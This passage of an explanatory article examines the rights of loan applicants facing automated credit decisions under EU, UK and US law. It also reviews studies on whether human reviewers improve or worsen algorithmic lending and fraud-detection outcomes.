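Even a small contract can raise these questions. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused to give a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The refusal was hard to understand because her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025).

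In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK was entitled to know "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. Dun & Bradstreet did not have to hand over its algorithm, and a complicated formula would not have been a good explanation. The company could show how much a change in her data would have changed the result. For example, Nadia's lender might tell her that it would have approved the loan if she had been in her current job for a year instead of four months.

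If the company believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the person's right to an explanation against the company's interest in secrecy. The Court ruled that a country cannot decide the outcome in advance, as Austrian law had done by generally excluding trade secrets from what people could demand.

This kind of explanation also helps the person who reviews the refusal. If Nadia has in fact had her job for three years, she can see from the explanation which error to correct, and the reviewer can see what to check.

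### The law in December 2026

Since 20 November 2026, the Consumer Credit Directive has given applicants a right to human intervention whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data. This right is broader than Article 22 in one respect, because it applies even if an employee made the final decision. Nadia can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that refuses her must also tell her that it used automated processing and how to contest the result.

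The directive does not require a person to look at every refusal first, which may be because of the staff time this would take. Suppose a lender refuses 4,000 applications a month and a proper review takes 30 minutes. Reviewing every refusal would take 2,000 hours a month, the work of about 13 full-time employees. If one refused applicant in 20 asks for a review, the lender needs only 100 hours. But people who don't understand their rights, or who assume the computer must be correct, will not ask.

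The directive applies to lenders through national law, and some countries are late in adapting theirs. In early October, the European Commission gave Spain two months to adapt its rules (Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar la normativa de créditos* (2026)). Two days after the directive began to apply, Radar Digital's *BNPL in the EU* (2026) reported that implementation still varied between countries. Where the national law is missing, a refused applicant may have to rely on Article 22. The AI Act's oversight duties do not protect her yet because they have been postponed.

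In November 2025, the Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, a lender could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. This would settle an uncertainty in the current text, which could be read strictly to mean that automation is never necessary when an employee could do the work. It would also remove one reason for lenders to involve people in the decision, though applicants would keep the right to human intervention afterwards.

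The proposal is not yet law. According to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, the member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet agreed its own.

Britain has already gone further in relaxing this rule. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the British version of Article 22 in February 2026. Companies may now let software alone make most kinds of significant decision, if they inform the person and allow them to comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The stricter rule still applies mainly to decisions that use special categories of data. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so having a clerk sign whatever the software produces should not be enough.

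US federal law gives Nadia no right to a human reviewer, but she would get an explanation of a refusal without a dispute. A lender must tell a refused applicant the specific main reasons, or how to obtain them, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score. It must give the reasons that actually led to the refusal, however complicated the model. If the lender used a credit report, the applicant can also get a free copy and dispute any mistakes in it.

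The US notice reaches people who would never think to ask, but the reason "length of employment" gives Nadia little help if her record is correct and her circumstances are unusual. The European right lets her explain those circumstances to a person. Whether this improves her chances of a fair decision depends on what that person does.

### Overseers with a fair or a biased adviser

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether people prevent discrimination by an AI system. They recruited 1,411 professionals in banking and human resources in Italy and Germany.

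The researchers first had 528 members of the public act as applicants. To simulate a loan, each applicant received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and could return any amount to the lender. To simulate a job, they added up numbers for five minutes. The researchers then trained models to predict who would repay or perform well. The "generic" models used gender and nationality as well as age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" models did not use gender or nationality.

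Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair. Bankers earned money according to how much one of their chosen borrowers returned. About a third of the professionals got no AI advice, a third got advice from a fair model, and a third got advice from a generic model. The researchers told the last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

| Advice | Effect on gender | Effect on nationality |
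|---|---|---|
| None | Professionals favoured women | Professionals favoured Germans |
| Fair model | The preference for women disappeared | Bias remained |
| Generic model, which favoured men and Germans | Professionals favoured men | Professionals discriminated against Italians |

The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair model than the discriminatory one. Even when a model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice, whichever model they had.

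This failure differs from the automation bias described earlier because the professionals often overruled the AI. They did so partly to suit their own preferences, however, and the biased advice still shifted their choices. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, the professionals said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and asked for better guidance on when to overrule the AI. The EU Policy Lab (2025), the part of the Joint Research Centre that ran the study, concluded that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

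The experiment supports that conclusion, but a good reviewer may be able to do more than it shows. The professionals could not phone an applicant or ask for a document, so they could add only their opinion. They also chose between two strangers for small sums, whereas a loan officer decides whether one person gets credit and may later have to justify the decision.

In the lending test, the fair models were less accurate than the generic one, at 84.5% against 91.7%. A lender might object to the lower accuracy, although the researchers did not check either figure on a separate set of applicants. The comparison between people with and without advice is stronger evidence, because people were assigned to models at random.

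### Two million car-loan applications

A large US car lender unintentionally ran a much bigger test of whether people lend better than machines. When it introduced automated underwriting software, which decides whether to lend and on what terms, it kept its human underwriters and randomly assigned each application to either an underwriter or the software. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams (2021), in *Rise of the Machines*, studied about 2 million of these applications, which led to about 140,000 loans.

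Human underwriters earned a profit of 26.4% on their loans. The software earned 2.7 percentage points more, or 10.2% more in relative terms. Its borrowers were 1.6 points less likely to default, a relative reduction of 6.8%, and paid interest rates 0.44 points higher. The published version of *Rise of the Machines* reports that people and software did about equally well on simple, low-risk loans, but people did worse as loans became riskier and more complicated.

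Some of the difference came from what the underwriters stood to gain. The lender competed with others for each loan, and it had stricter rules for risky borrowers who wanted to borrow more than 125% of the car's value. Human underwriters used their judgement to get around this limit, approving an unusual number of risky borrowers just below it and charging them less. After three years, about 13% of the software's loans just below the limit had defaulted, compared with about 21% of the human underwriters' loans.

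These results are good evidence about profit but much weaker evidence about fairness to applicants, because a higher interest rate earns the lender more and costs the borrower more. Jansen and colleagues measured the performance only of loans that had been made, so their results do not show how many applicants the person or the software wrongly refused. They also compared a person alone with software alone, whereas European law gives Nadia a human review of the software's decision.

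### What a loan officer can add

A Chinese small-business lender has tried combining AI with loan officers. It used only loan officers until 2020 and only AI from 2021. In mid-2023 it brought officers back because a legal cap on interest rates had led the AI to reject too many applications. An officer now reads the AI's report, talks to the applicant for about half an hour, and makes the final decision. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the AI's recommendations would have earned.

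On average, the officers reduced profit by only about 0.5% of the amount lent, and they improved it in 52% of cases. Large gains on some loans nearly offset large losses on others, and Chen and colleagues tried to explain these differences.

Officers did better when they used information that the AI had trouble measuring, such as whether a borrower's family would help or why the borrower was involved in a lawsuit. They did worse when they knew the borrower personally, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. They also did worse during the busiest hours and in the half hour before dinner. Complexity and tiredness together explained more of the variation in their performance than either the extra information or the officers' personal incentives.

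The AI had recommended refusing 61% of the loans that the officers approved. Human discretion therefore gave many borrowers credit they would not otherwise have received, at little average cost to the lender. But Chen and colleagues looked only at approved loans, so they could not count the good applicants the officers turned away.

Two experiments support discretion more strongly. In *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that supplies credit scores to firms selling goods on credit. They gave a randomly chosen half of those firms a slider for adjusting the machine's score. Chen and colleagues report that the firms with more discretion reduced their credit risk further, especially with private clients who had no social media accounts. The machine presumably had less data on those clients, so a person could add more.

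In Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), the researcher Tian Lu describes a field experiment in which some loan evaluators could see the main reasons for an algorithm's recommendation. These evaluators did not disagree with the algorithm much more often, but they were better at choosing when to disagree, particularly when the reasons seemed to contradict one another. They rejected fewer good applicants without approving many more bad ones. Too much disagreement made decisions worse. Lu gives no figures in the article, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

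The argument against discretion is that officers can introduce errors as well as correct them, and applicants rarely learn which has happened. The Joint Research Centre's professionals were influenced by their own preferences, and the car underwriters by their incentives. Khoei cites Howell and colleagues (2024), who found that automation reduces discrimination in credit decisions.

Both sides seem right about different kinds of review. An employee who looks at the same score and form as the software can add little, and may only replace a consistent bias with an inconsistent one. But if the employee learns that Nadia missed payments while she was in hospital, they have good reason to decide differently. The European right to give one's point of view is therefore more valuable than simply having a person involved. The lender is not allowed to seek health data for the assessment, yet this may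 be just what the applicant wants to explain. The lender could perhaps consider it with her explicit consent, but the directive's ban makes this uncertain.

Lenders should also record each time an employee overrules the software, with the reason, and compare the results between groups. Suppose reviewers reverse 20% of refusals for men and 8% for women. The gap could reflect real differences between the cases, or the same reviewers could be requiring stronger evidence from women. The second explanation becomes more likely if women approved on review repay more often than men approved on review.

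Wrong refusals are harder to measure, because a lender never finds out whether the people it turned away would have repaid. It could approve a small random sample of applicants who fell just short of its cut-off and track whether they repay. The lender would lose some money on defaults, but it would learn how many good borrowers the cut-off excludes and whether its reviewers are finding them.

### A card payment cannot wait

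When Nadia pays for petrol with a card, her bank has a second or two to decide whether the payment is fraudulent. No employee could investigate in that time.

Suppose a bank's software checks 1 million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. It catches 80% of the fraud and wrongly flags 0.5% of the genuine payments.

| | Flagged | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent payments | 800 | 200 |
| Genuine payments | 4,995 | 994,005 |

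About 86% of the flagged payments are genuine, even though the software classifies nearly every payment correctly. If employees spent two minutes on each flagged payment, they would need 193 hours, and most of the customers would have left the shop before an employee reached their payment.

Banks deal with both kinds of error after the software has acted. When the software flags a payment, the bank can hold or decline it and message the customer to ask whether she made it. The customer is a better approver than a bank employee because she knows the answer. If she says yes, she can usually pay on the second attempt. This check fails if a thief also has her phone or a fraudster has talked her into making the payment herself.

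If the software lets a fraudulent payment through, the bank can repay the money. EU law normally requires the bank to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, and usually limits the customer's own loss to €50 unless she was grossly careless, so the bank bears most of the cost of the fraud it misses.

A wrongly refused loan is much harder to put right. Nadia may lose the car, and perhaps a job she needed it for, and a later payment would not restore either. She can apply to another lender, but if that lender buys the same score, it will probably refuse her too.

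European law partly reflects this difference. The GDPR's explanatory text lets national law authorise automated decisions for monitoring fraud, and the AI Act leaves fraud detection out of its high-risk category for credit scoring. A single declined payment probably does not affect someone enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR.

Fraud software can also lead a bank to freeze an account. For the first hour, the freeze may be an emergency measure to stop a thief from emptying the account. After two weeks, the customer may be unable to pay her rent, and the bank has had ample time to have an employee review the evidence. The law and the bank's own rules should therefore set a deadline after which the freeze ends unless an employee has reviewed it and decided to continue it.
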